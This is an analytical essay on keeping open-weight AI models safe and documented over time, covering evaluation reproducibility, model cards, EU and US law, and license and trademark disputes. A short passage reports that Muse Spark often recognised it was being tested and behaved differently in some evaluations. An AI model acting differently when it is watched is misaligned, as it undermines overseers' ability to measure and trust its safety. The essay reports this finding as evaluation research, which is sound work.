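Outsiders have done parts of this work. OctoAI had the withdrawn WizardLM-2 tested, volunteers maintained VibeVoice's code, and OnPrem.ai traced a fault in Apertus 1.5, though its developers were still available to correct it. None of these groups has shown that it can keep a model's behavior safe for years. Doing so seems feasible for a narrow product such as the clinic's, where the firm can list the dangerous mistakes and filter for them, but much less so for a general assistant, whose users may ask about anything.

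EU law would not block such a firm. Under the Commission's draft, someone who supports another developer's open software does not become its manufacturer unless they substantially modify it. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, security fixes generally do not count as substantial modifications. A large retraining that changed the model's risks might count.

The firm would still need enough customers. At the $1.2 million a year assumed earlier for a patching team, 60 hospitals could split the cost for $20,000 each. But if the firm publishes its patches under an open license, hospitals can use them without paying. If only 12 keep paying, each has to pay $100,000, and some of those may then wait for the others to pay.

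## Keeping evaluation results and test materials available

A firm that takes over maintaining another developer's model has to write its own safety tests unless the developer left usable ones. The developer's tests also matter to people who use the model without maintaining it. If a developer reports that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, a hospital can check that figure only with the test materials used to measure it.

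### What it takes to repeat a safety test

| What an outsider needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact checkpoint | The outsider tests a version with different safety training |
| The prompts | Different instructions before each question raise or lower the score |
| The test set and its version | The model answers different questions |
| The scoring code | Two programs mark the same model differently |
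| Sampling settings and number of attempts | Answers vary at random, and extra attempts give the model more chances |
| The tools | The model can no longer search or run code as it did in the original test |
| The logs | Nobody can tell whether the model solved a task or remembered the answer |

Some tests need a lot of material. University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes PropensityBench, which has 5,874 scenarios and 6,648 tools. Meta used it on its closed model Muse Spark.

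Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* contains a score that outsiders can't check because two details are missing. Muse Spark solved none of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking skill. For comparison, Meta cited the 11% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 on an earlier version of the test with 11 scenarios. GPT-5.4 solved five of those at least once, in what Meta called "some undisclosed number of attempts".

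Suppose the two versions differ by a single scenario. An average of 11% over 11 scenarios is equivalent to 1.21 solved scenarios. GPT-5.4's score on the other ten would then be about 12% if it never solved the extra scenario, or about 2% if it solved it almost every time.

The number of attempts also affects the score. If the five solved scenarios were equally hard, GPT-5.4 solved each of them about 24% of the time. Someone who ran every scenario once would get a score of zero about a quarter of the time (0.76⁵), even if OpenAI's figure was right.

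Some gaps in reported results don't change which model scored higher. Meta notes that Anthropic reported 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 on 37 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, another hacking test, while Muse Spark scored 65.4% on all 40. Claude would have scored 86% even if it had failed the other three.

In another part of the report, Meta identifies three comparison models only as "OSSModel A", "B" and "C", so nobody outside Meta can repeat the comparison. Meta also measured refusals of dangerous requests on its deployed system, which includes protections around the model. That made sense for a closed model, but such a figure would be a poor guide to how downloaded weights behave.

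When all the material is public, outsiders can find out why scores disagree. In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 48.8% on MMLU, a set of exam questions, on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, although Meta had reported about 63%. Hugging Face staff tested the same weights with several public scoring programs. The model scored 63.6% with one that compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The leaderboard's program compared the probabilities of the full written answers, which accounted for much of the difference.

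### What model cards leave out

Most users look for safety information in the model card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, 425 stated a license, 376 had safety-specific fields, and 106 had an acceptable use policy.

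They also searched the cards for words linked to particular dangers, and 256 cards contained words from the list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This count is probably too high, because the list includes every word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that merely advertised a model's coding capabilities would count.

The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these words a card contained. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google used these words more often than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. If this rough measure is reliable, developers lose few users by documenting a model badly, so they have little commercial reason to do it well.

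Many model cards included a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" but no description of how it had been tested or when its safeguards failed. Few listed the other models used to develop it, for example to write its training data or grade its answers.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card, a standard use policy, and a revised Apache license that includes the policy. The safety card would name the exact base checkpoint and describe each stage of safety training. It would also report how the model responded to harmful requests made directly, reworded, framed as role play, or built up over several turns. For each test, the developer would give the number of questions, the date, and whether a person or another model judged the answers.

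The card would apply to only one checkpoint, and anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to update or replace the card. The clinic company could then see that the developer's results did not cover its own version.

The proposal's main weakness is that it makes benchmark results optional, along with the field for stating whether the code and data are available. A developer could fill in everything else without giving outsiders a way to check it. Chae and colleagues accept that developers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by model hubs as remedies. They also leave cryptographic signing of cards to future work. Hugging Face normally keeps earlier versions of a card, but only while the model's page exists.

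### Meta's promised report

Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026 with detailed safety results in the model card and a promise to publish a full evaluation report "soon". More than seven weeks later, in early December, no such report was easy to find, though Meta may have published it somewhere less visible.

Meta had been quicker to publish reports on its closed models. It launched the first Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, and The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported that a full security report would follow. Meta dated that report April 28. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* was already online when that model launched on July 9. The open-weight model, the only Muse Spark model Meta cannot recall, therefore appears to have had the longest wait for a report.

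Reports on the other versions are a poor substitute for one on the open model. The open model had extra safety training, so its weights differ from those behind Meta's own Muse Spark 1.2 service. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) calls the open model by the closed version's name, which could lead readers to the wrong results. The promised report could also be narrow. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, on a mode that coordinates several agents, covered only a "targeted subset" of the earlier tests.

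Meta wrote that the open model met the thresholds its safety framework requires for release. Outsiders can run their own tests on the weights, but they need Meta's tests and settings to examine that claim. The report on version 1.1 has appendices on configurations and sample sizes, so Meta can supply at least some of this. Meta also evaluated the open model before releasing it, so the company must already have had much of the material. Promising to publish the report on the same day as the weights would have taken little extra work, and anyone could have checked whether Meta kept the promise.

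### Two public records that closed in 2025

Papers with Code was a free website that linked research papers to their code and ranked models by benchmark results. Meta, which had owned it since 2019, closed it in July 2025. Researchers lost the searchable tables, the pages that older papers linked to, and a shared place to add or correct results. Hugging Face started a page of trending papers as a partial replacement.

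Papers with Code's results mostly survived because it had regularly published its data under an open license, and copies are still available on Hugging Face. Most of the figures came from the research papers, so the archive preserves researchers' claims but seldom contains the logs needed to check them.

Hugging Face kept better records for its Open LLM Leaderboard. It ran the same tests on more than 13,000 open models, using its own machines. It retired the leaderboard in March 2025, saying the tests were becoming outdated and might push developers to improve the wrong things. It left the scores online, along with many models' answers to individual questions, so outsiders can still check the scoring for mistakes.

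The free testing ended. A developer with a new model can still run the public test program, but has to pay for the computing, and users have to trust that the developer ran it properly. Both records survived because the people running the sites had published the underlying data before the sites closed. But much of that data now depends on Hugging Face, as do the weights of most open models.

Outsiders can also save records without the owner's help. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, archives and grades the training-data summaries that EU law requires developers to publish. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The part on user data scores 86% for transparency, while the part on synthetic and other data scores 16%.

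Meta had updated the summary on July 8, about two weeks before the evaluation, and AIAL noted that an earlier version seemed to have existed but was missing. If Meta changes the summary again, readers can compare the new version with the archived copy, but they cannot compare either with the missing version unless someone else saved it. The archived copy also lets readers catch mistakes in the evaluation, which in one place calls the document a summary for "MAI Image 2", apparently text left over from another entry.

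### What EU law requires developers to keep

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document new models. Most of these records are for regulators or business customers.

| Record | Who can see it | Does the open-source exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes |
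| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Yes |
| Summary of the training data | The public | No |
| Safety report on a model with systemic risk, under the code of practice | The AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | No |

The code of practice is a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Developers that sign it agree to keep each version of their technical documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, and to answer requests from companies building on the model, normally within 14 days. The code encourages them to consider publishing the documentation but does not require it. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in July 2025, so it has to show compliance in other ways.

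A hospital gains little from documentation that only regulators can see, and it cannot simply ask them for a copy because they must protect confidential information. The Act's list of what companies building on a model must receive includes its design, its intended tasks and how to connect it to other software, but does not specifically mention safety test results. The ten-year duty is also weak in practice because the developer normally stores the documents itself. If the developer goes bankrupt, officials may have a copy only if they had already asked for one.

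To use the open-source exemption, a developer must release the model under a license that lets people freely use, change and share it, and must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Chae and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model has systemic risk when its developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it.

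A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters (those used to process each token) times the number of training tokens. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so Meta would cross the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 42 billion)), a plausible amount for a model of this size. The license's restrictions probably rule out the exemption anyway.

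Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that whether Meta published Muse Wonder's weights would determine how it files in Europe. Publication alone would not secure the exemption, because the license and the training compute also count.

As with the Cyber Resilience Act, a developer may owe users more when its license is stricter. A company building on Muse Spark Open can probably demand documentation from Meta, while one building on a smaller Apache-licensed model probably gets only the training summary and whatever else the developer chooses to publish.

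California also requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Chae and colleagues say this leaves out most open-weight models.

### When developers should keep tests private

One good reason for developers to withhold some test materials is that published answers can end up in training data. Meta's staff read the logs of MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning skill based on past competitions, and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to be recalling winning solutions in some cases. *Life After Llama* recounts allegations that the training data for Meta's Llama 4 contained benchmark answers. Meta denied training on test sets, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the data.

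Publishing a safety test can spoil it even if no model has learned the answers, because a model that recognizes the test may behave better in it than it does with real users. According to Meta, the safety organization Apollo Research found that Muse Spark showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta's follow-up found that this affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, mostly ones whose materials were not public. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch.

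Dangerous content is a stronger reason for secrecy. A log of a model correctly explaining how to make a chemical weapon is a set of instructions, and a detailed scoring guide would show an attacker which steps matter most. Privacy can also justify withholding material. If the clinic company tests its model on real patients' notes, people may still recognize a patient with a rare disease even after the company removes the names. The company could publish a similar test with invented patients and keep the real notes private.

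A sealed deposit would let a developer keep a test secret now and still prove later what it contained. The developer would put the questions, answers, scoring code and logs in one file, add a long random string so that nobody can guess the contents, publish the file's checksum next to the score, and give the file to an archive. Years later, an auditor could compare checksums to confirm that nobody had altered the file, and then repeat the test. The developer would have to state at the start which deposit supports which score. Otherwise it could deposit twenty tests and later open only the one with the best result.

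A developer worried only about leaked answers can publish the test after replacing it with a new one. Outsiders can then check old scores, and it matters less if later models train on the questions. Delaying publication does not help when a test contains weapons instructions, which may be just as dangerous in five years, or patients' notes, which will still be private.

The developer could also publish part of the test immediately. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the developer publishes 200 chosen at random. If a later model gets 90% of the published questions right but only 70% of the others, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the model has probably trained on the published questions.

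Vetted researchers can examine material that should never become public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers could mistake a narrow inspection for a thorough one. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

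Researchers can run an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but they need the developer to give them access to its private tests, logs and training records. The developer also needs to keep this material after the study ends, because a second team cannot check the first team's conclusions if the logs have been deleted.

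## Who can enforce a developer's promise

A model license mostly sets conditions for users and places few duties on the developer. If the developer stops fixing faults, the clinic company will have little in the license to enforce, although the developer could enforce the license against the company.

The company can hold the developer to a promise only if the developer made it elsewhere, such as in a blog post or on a support page, and a law lets the company sue over it.

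### The clause Neo4j added to an open license

Neo4j sells a graph database, which stores records and the links between them. It once offered its Enterprise Edition under either a paid license or the AGPL. For version 3.4, it kept the full text of the AGPL but added the Commons Clause, which restricts selling the software.

The AGPL's drafters expected additions like this. Under section 7, if a program's notice places it under the AGPL with a further restriction, "you may remove that term". John Mark Suhy, whose company PureThink had been a Neo4j reseller, relied on this section to replace the license with the plain AGPL. A foundation he helped set up released the resulting database as ONgDB, and he promoted it as free and open source.

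Neo4j sued for false advertising, among other things. That claim depended on whether Suhy could remove the clause, and Judge Edward Davila decided he could not. In a passage reproduced in the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*, Davila pointed out that "you" in the AGPL means the licensee. Section 10, which forbids "you" to impose further restrictions, therefore applies to people who receive the program and not to its owner. He thought any other reading would limit Neo4j's right to license its own software on the terms it chose.

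In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld an early injunction against Suhy. According to the passage quoted in *OSI Neo4j PureThink* (2022), the judges held that section 7 lets people remove only restrictions that another licensee added. The decision is non-precedential, so it does not bind courts in other cases. In *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC* (2023), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Davila treated the section 7 question as settled between these parties. He also ruled that Suhy had unlawfully removed copyright information, and in 2024 he awarded Neo4j $597,000.

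Bradley Kühn, who helped write the AGPL, thinks the courts misread it. In *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink*, Kühn (2022) quotes a drafting note in which the Free Software Foundation, the license's publisher, expressed particular concern about "program authors" who add terms such as a ban on commercial use. Kühn also argues that section 7 would have little purpose if it did not apply to the original owner, because section 10 already stops later distributors from adding restrictions.

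Suhy's side appealed the final judgment. Software Freedom Conservancy (2025), the nonprofit where Kühn works, told the Ninth Circuit that Neo4j had chosen to adopt the whole AGPL and that any ambiguity should count against Neo4j. It also argued that the 2022 decision does not bind the judges in this appeal. The Free Software Foundation (2025) filed a brief disputing what Neo4j had said about the foundation and its license. No ruling was easy to find by early December 2026.

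Davila was probably right that section 10 does not bind the owner, but Suhy didn't need to rely on section 10. Section 7 lets licensees remove added restrictions, and Neo4j granted that permission when it used the AGPL's text. An owner can be free to attach a restriction and still have agreed that recipients may remove it. Neo4j could have avoided the contradiction by writing its own license, and the Free Software Foundation allows people to use parts of the AGPL's text to do so.

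Some model releases also add terms to a familiar license, as GLM-5.3 does with MIT and Apertus does with Apache 2.0. Neither license has a clause like section 7, so users of these models would have a weaker argument than Suhy's even if he won his appeal.

The advertising part of the case could be more useful to them. If calling software with a Commons Clause "free and open source" is false, a developer takes a similar risk when it describes a model with banned uses as open source. A competitor that releases its own models under Apache 2.0 would have a reason to sue.

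### Vizio and the rights of someone who bought a television

While Suhy was defending himself against an owner, Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) is trying to enforce a license on software it does not own. It bought Vizio televisions from 2018 onward and found that they ran Linux. Linux is licensed under version 2 of the GPL, which requires a company that distributes the program to supply the source code or offer it to "any third party". PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV* counts six failed attempts by Vizio to supply the code.

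SFC sued Vizio in California in October 2021 for breach of contract. According to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026), copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases over the General Public License. SFC instead sued as a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone who didn't make the contract but whom it was meant to help. For example, when a customer buys life insurance, the customer's widow can sue if the insurer doesn't pay.

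A California court asks whether the outsider would benefit from the contract, whether providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and whether letting the outsider sue fits the parties' aims and reasonable expectations. The words "any third party" help SFC, but heise online's *TV Software* reports that the judge saw contradictions in the Free Software Foundation's statements about its licenses.

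Vizio first argued that this was a copyright case and belonged in federal court. A federal judge sent it back to state court in 2022 because a contractual duty to hand over source code goes beyond what copyright law provides. In December 2023 the state judge, Sandy Leal, refused to end the case in Vizio's favor before trial. Her decision only allowed SFC to continue its case, although heise online treats the 2023 rulings as establishing that buyers can enforce these licenses. DLA Piper still called that question undecided in January 2026.

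SFC's own attempt to win without a trial failed in March 2024. The GPL gives a distributor more than one way to supply source code, and SFC had asked for a ruling on only one.

In December 2025 Vizio won a narrower point in the Orange County Superior Court. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), Leal held that Vizio does not have to let people reinstall software on their televisions while keeping the televisions working. She read the GPL's phrase "scripts used to control compilation and installation" as helping people reuse the code elsewhere, and reasoned that the drafters could easily have written a right to reinstall if they had wanted one. SFC called the ruling irrelevant because it had never claimed that televisions must keep working after users modify them.

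Leal sent the central question to a jury in February 2026. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, the jury will also consider a simpler argument, that SFC has a direct contract with Vizio and so does not need to be a third-party beneficiary. SFC says that a menu on the television offered the source code to anyone who asked, and that one of its employees accepted the offer through customer support. The two sides dispute who made the request and when.

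The trial has been delayed repeatedly. Leal was busy with another case in January 2026, and the new date of August 10 passed without a reported verdict. In September, Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026".

A win for SFC would help people who use open models, but mostly against companies that redistribute the models rather than against developers. Suppose a license required anyone who redistributes a model to pass on its safety documents. If a company supplied the model to a hospital without them, the hospital might be able to demand them without owning any rights in the model. Developers could encourage or prevent such lawsuits by stating in the license whether recipients may enforce it.

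The case cannot help a user whose developer never promised patches. SFC wants Vizio to hand over existing code, under a duty written in the license. Leal's December ruling shows how unwilling a court may be to add a duty missing from the license, such as writing fixes. She cited the rule that courts should read unwritten terms into a contract only out of "obvious necessity". A model without patches still runs, so a judge would probably not find patches necessary.

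### Suing over a promise that was never a contract

In American law, a promise can be enforceable even if it "was never a contract", as CentOS's defenders said of its end-of-life date. Under **promissory estoppel**, a court can enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even if they gave nothing in return. In California, the person suing has to show a clear promise, reasonable and foreseeable reliance on it, and a resulting loss.

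*Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009) applied the doctrine to a free online service. Cecilia Barnes had asked Yahoo for months to remove fake profiles of her that a former boyfriend had posted. A Yahoo executive eventually called and said she would handle it personally. Nothing happened for about two months, and Barnes sued. The Ninth Circuit let her pursue the claim because the executive had made her a specific promise. The judges added that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough, and that a company can protect itself by making clear that it does not intend to be bound.

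A blog post addressed to everyone is closer to a general policy than to that telephone call. The developer would also point to the "as is" wording in its license and say that nobody should have expected more. This argument is weaker if the developer made a specific promise after the release or to a particular user. A hospital that is about to depend on a support date should therefore email the developer, explain its plans, and ask for confirmation. A clear reply would be much better evidence than the original post.

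### Advertising and consumer law

Advertising law requires a false or misleading statement, but nobody has to have personally relied on the promise. Under the federal Lanham Act, which Neo4j used against Suhy, companies can sue if the statement harmed their sales or reputation, but ordinary consumers cannot. Vague boasts usually don't create liability. Fenwick's *Interoperable or Infringing* says that a recent Ninth Circuit decision leaves competitors some room to make general and vague comparative claims, but not objective or measurable ones. "The most dependable open model" is probably a boast, while "patched within 30 days" is a checkable claim.

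These laws don't clearly cover broken promises. A developer that promises five years of fixes and stops after two has not necessarily said anything false, because it may have meant the promise when it made it. The case against the developer is much stronger if internal documents show that it only ever budgeted for two years.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair as well as deceptive practices, so it does not always need to prove deception. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program. Gateway had collected customers' personal information under a promise not to share it, then changed its privacy policy and rented the information out. The FTC treated it as unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

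A developer's attempt to impose new restrictions on people who already have a checkpoint would be much easier to challenge than a license change on the next version, because the license change would take away nothing they already have.

The FTC has also looked at withdrawn support. In 2016 Nest, owned by Google's parent company, shut down the service behind the Revolv home controller, and the devices stopped working. Revolv had sold them with a "lifetime subscription". FTC staff investigated but closed the matter, partly because Nest was offering refunds. Refunds would do little for someone who downloaded a model for free, although they could lose more than the price of a home controller.

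California's Unfair Competition Law lets private people and businesses sue only if they have lost money or property. They can get an order to stop the practice and the return of money they paid, but not damages. A clinic company that spent $200,000 adapting its product to a free model has lost money, but it could not recover that money from the developer, which never received it.

### Three statements tested

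These statements are invented. The ratings assume that a user relied on the statement and that the developer later broke it.

| Statement | Promissory estoppel | Advertising and consumer law |
|---|---|---|
| "We plan to keep this open" | Weak | Weak, unless the plan was a lie |
| "This version will always be free" | Fairly strong for that version | Strong if the developer later charges people who have it |
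| "We will issue security fixes until 2031" | Strongest | Strong if the developer never intended or budgeted for it |

A developer that says "We plan to keep this open" is stating an intention, which it is allowed to change. HashiCorp's remark that it was "not interested in exotic licensing schemes" had much the same weakness. A user could win a claim only by showing that the developer had no such plan when it made the statement, for example with a memo from the week before that scheduled a stricter license.

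"This version will always be free" is a real but narrow promise. "Free" might mean that the model costs nothing or that people can use it as they like. The promise doesn't cover the next version or oblige anyone to keep the download page up. It adds little for a user with an MIT license, but it could be valuable to someone whose license lets the developer revoke permission at will, because the developer would have to explain why it had said "always".

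The promise of security fixes is the easiest to enforce because it specifies both the work and an end date. It still leaves room for dispute, since the developer might fix only the worst flaws or take six months over each one. Bad dosing advice probably doesn't count as a security flaw.

Even the promise's end date, "until 2031", is unclear. Suppose the developer stops at the end of 2028, and an outside firm will do the work for $100,000 a year. The clinic company has lost two years of fixes, worth $200,000, if the promise ran to the start of 2031, or three years, worth $300,000, if it ran to the end of that year. In a promissory estoppel case, the court might instead award only what the company spent because it believed the promise, such as $60,000 on adapting its software. Legal fees could easily exceed that, so a developer that breaks its promise to a thousand small users may never be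 sued. The low chance of a lawsuit keeps q low in the inequality K > qD + R, even when the promise was clear.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, gave it tens of millions of dollars, and had the money to take it to court. In 2024 he sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that they had abandoned their founding promise to develop AI for the benefit of humanity and not just for profit. Part of his complaint was that OpenAI had stopped sharing its technology.

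OpenAI's founding statements were less definite than its name suggests. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" promises an effort, and "when applicable" lets OpenAI judge when to make it. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later published, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building advanced AI. Elon Musk replied "Yup". He would have had difficulty claiming afterward that he had relied on a promise to publish everything.

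Musk had better arguments about OpenAI's charitable purpose, because he had donated to a nonprofit. When the judge denied him a preliminary injunction in March 2025, she considered it a toss-up whether his emails and other evidence could establish a contract or a charitable trust.

On May 18, 2026, the judge and jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, according to KQED's *Law and Justice*. The trial therefore did not settle whether founding statements about openness are enforceable.

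It does show how easily a slow retreat from a promise can defeat a lawsuit. OpenAI became less open over several years, so no one could name a single day when it broke its word. In California, people generally have four years to sue over a written contract and two over an unwritten one. A developer that gradually moves staff off safety fixes creates the same difficulty for its users. The clinic company should record each fault it reports and each fix that doesn't arrive, and get legal advice after the first serious lapse.

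Musk was also an unusual plaintiff because he could point to his donations and to private emails with the founders. Someone who had only downloaded an OpenAI model would have had neither.

### Laws on false statements about safety

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden developers of the models trained with the most computing power to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Any of these developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework for handling those risks, follow it, and make no false statements about whether they are following it. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

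This could turn some voluntary promises into duties. If a large developer wrote in its framework that it would keep testing its released weights and publish fixes for certain dangers, failing to do so would break the law. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, so outsiders would at least find out.

SB 53 covers claims like Meta's statement that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in its safety framework, provided that Meta has trained a model above the law's computing threshold. Meta would then risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the statement were false. Only California's attorney general can seek that penalty, so users who believed the statement could not sue under SB 53.

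The developer in the first section's table expected to lose $2.5 million by abandoning patches that cost $6 million. One certain penalty of $1 million would raise that loss to only $3.5 million. It would take four such penalties to make keeping the promise cheaper than breaking it.

SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving things like weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. It would not cover a false claim that a model gives safe dosing advice, though advertising law might.

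New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also bans false statements and leaves enforcement to the state. Its penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, when a developer of a general-purpose model gives regulators false information. These fines do not directly help a hospital that received the same false information in a model card.

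### Whether a court would order the work or only money

A hospital usually wants the fix more than compensation. This table covers US law, using California's rules where states differ.

| Route | Who may sue | What they must prove | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The people who made it | A valid agreement, a breach and usually a loss | Usually money; sometimes performance |
| Third-party beneficiary | Someone the contract was meant to benefit | That purpose, and a breach | The same, if the court accepts the claim |
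| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on the promise | A clear promise, reasonable reliance and a loss | Usually money, sometimes only what they spent |
| Lanham Act | A company with harmed sales or reputation | A false or misleading claim that matters to buyers | An order to stop the claim; money |
| Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, or people who lost money | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | An order to stop; refunds; penalties for prosecutors only |
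| FTC Act | The FTC | An unfair or deceptive practice | An order to stop; refunds in some cases |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A false safety statement, or failure to follow the framework | Up to $1 million per violation |

Specific performance is a court order to do what was promised. Courts grant it when money would be a poor substitute and the order is clear enough to enforce. It is the only remedy Software Freedom Conservancy seeks from Vizio. Baker Botts thinks the nonprofit may have trouble proving a financial loss, but notes that the court could order Vizio to provide the code.

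The same remedy would suit a promise to publish test logs or an old checkpoint, because the files exist and anyone can see whether the developer has handed them over. But if the developer had promised years of safety patches, a judge would have to keep deciding whether each fix was good enough, and courts avoid that kind of supervision. They also won't force particular engineers to work. Users who win a case over abandoned patches should expect money, and will then have to find someone else to write the fixes.

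A paid contract can make up for some of this by fixing the amount in advance. Suppose 60 hospitals each have a support contract under which the developer owes them $2,000 for every month in which it fails to supply the agreed fixes. The patching team costs $100,000 a month, while stopping work would cost the developer $120,000 a month plus lost support fees. Keeping the promise would then be cheaper even if the developer no longer cared about its reputation. Courts generally enforce such clauses between businesses if the sum was reasonable when they signed, so the hospitals should be able to explain why a month without fixes would cost each of them about $2,000.

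## What a foundation can hold a developer to

Hospitals can enforce a support contract only after the developer has broken it, and only if the developer still has money. A developer can make some promises harder to break by giving part of its control to a foundation, usually a nonprofit that no single company runs. The Linux Foundation, which hosts Valkey and the OpenMDW license, is a well-known example.

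### What a developer can hand over

| Asset | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|
| Trademark | Which programs or models may use the name |
| Web domain and model hub account | What people find at the official address |
| Code repository | Who can change the official version |
| Copyright | What license the owner offers for the work |
| Signing key | Which files pass as genuine |
| Money | Who gets paid for maintenance |

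Copyright gives a foundation limited control over a developer's later releases. A developer that transfers the copyright in an Apache 2.0 checkpoint to a foundation can still fine-tune that checkpoint and put stricter terms on the result, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone do so. The foundation could prevent this only by using a copyleft license, and only if copyright covers weights at all. Copyright would give it no control over a model that the developer trained from scratch.

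A foundation owns an asset only after the developer has legally transferred it. Some foundations host a project by supplying legal advice, publicity and perhaps a website, while the developer keeps the name and the accounts. The developer can then leave and take both with it. If the foundation owns the name and the accounts, the developer can still leave, but other people can carry on the project under the same name at the same address.

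The Linux Foundation often holds project assets through LF Projects, a Delaware company divided into separate series. The OpenSearch Project (2024), for example, is one of these series under its charter.

### Synadia's attempt to take back NATS

NATS is a system for passing messages, such as power and cooling readings in a data center, between programs. Its creator, Derek Collison, runs Synadia, a company that sells services built on it. In 2018 Synadia donated NATS to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts software for cloud services. CNCF (2018) listed 44 contributors to NATS.

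CNCF's charter requires donors to transfer their trademarks to the Linux Foundation. According to CNCF's *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025), Collison promised in writing to do this, but Major League Baseball disputed the name because fans call the Washington Nationals the Nats. CNCF paid for lawyers and rejected settlement terms that could have limited the community's use of the name. It then told Synadia it could either rename the project and keep "NATS" for its own products, or transfer the trademarks once the dispute was over. Synadia chose the transfer, and CNCF later reimbursed it $10,000 for registration costs, but Synadia never completed the transfer.

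For years, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) controlled the nats.io domain and the GitHub repositories, while Synadia held the registered trademarks. On March 27, 2025, Synadia's lawyers demanded that CNCF hand over both the domain and the repositories within two weeks. Synadia planned to leave CNCF and put the NATS server under the Business Source License, which HashiCorp had chosen for Terraform. Each version would have become available under Apache 2.0 after a delay of up to four years.

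CNCF refused and made the dispute public on April 24, according to heise online's *Is a split imminent?*. CNCF also asked the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel Synadia's registrations.

Synadia's lawyers argued that the company had only promised to transfer the trademarks, and that the promise was "too vague to be enforceable". Synadia also claimed to do 97% of the work on NATS, according to The Stack's *We want it back*. CNCF answered that Synadia had accepted its trademark policy in a membership contract, and that over 700 other organizations had contributed to NATS. Both figures could be right, since those organizations could have done the remaining 3%.

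The dispute ended within about a week. Collison explained in Runtime's *Synadia backs down from CNCF trademark dispute* that "the damage to the ecosystem and the ugliness is not worth it". On May 1, CNCF (2025) and Synadia announced that Synadia would assign both trademark registrations to the Linux Foundation. CNCF kept the domain and the repositories, and NATS stayed under Apache 2.0. Synadia remained free to build a proprietary version under a new name.

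The dispute was over the trademark. Synadia already had the right to use the code in a product with stricter terms, as long as it chose another name. Grafana had done something similar when it forked Cortex, another CNCF project, and called the result Mimir. Synadia wanted to call its restricted version NATS and offer it at the address where users already looked for NATS.

CNCF's control of the domain and the repositories also mattered, because Synadia had to ask for them. If Synadia had held those too, it could have changed the license first and left CNCF to sue. Instead, CNCF had time to publicize the demand, and the criticism that followed seems to have made Synadia give up before anyone ruled on the trademark. Once users knew what Synadia planned, its expected loss of goodwill (R in the inequality K > qD + R) rose.

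A developer's users have reason to check that a foundation has received the signed transfer, because NATS was exposed for seven years while its foundation had only a promise to sign one later.

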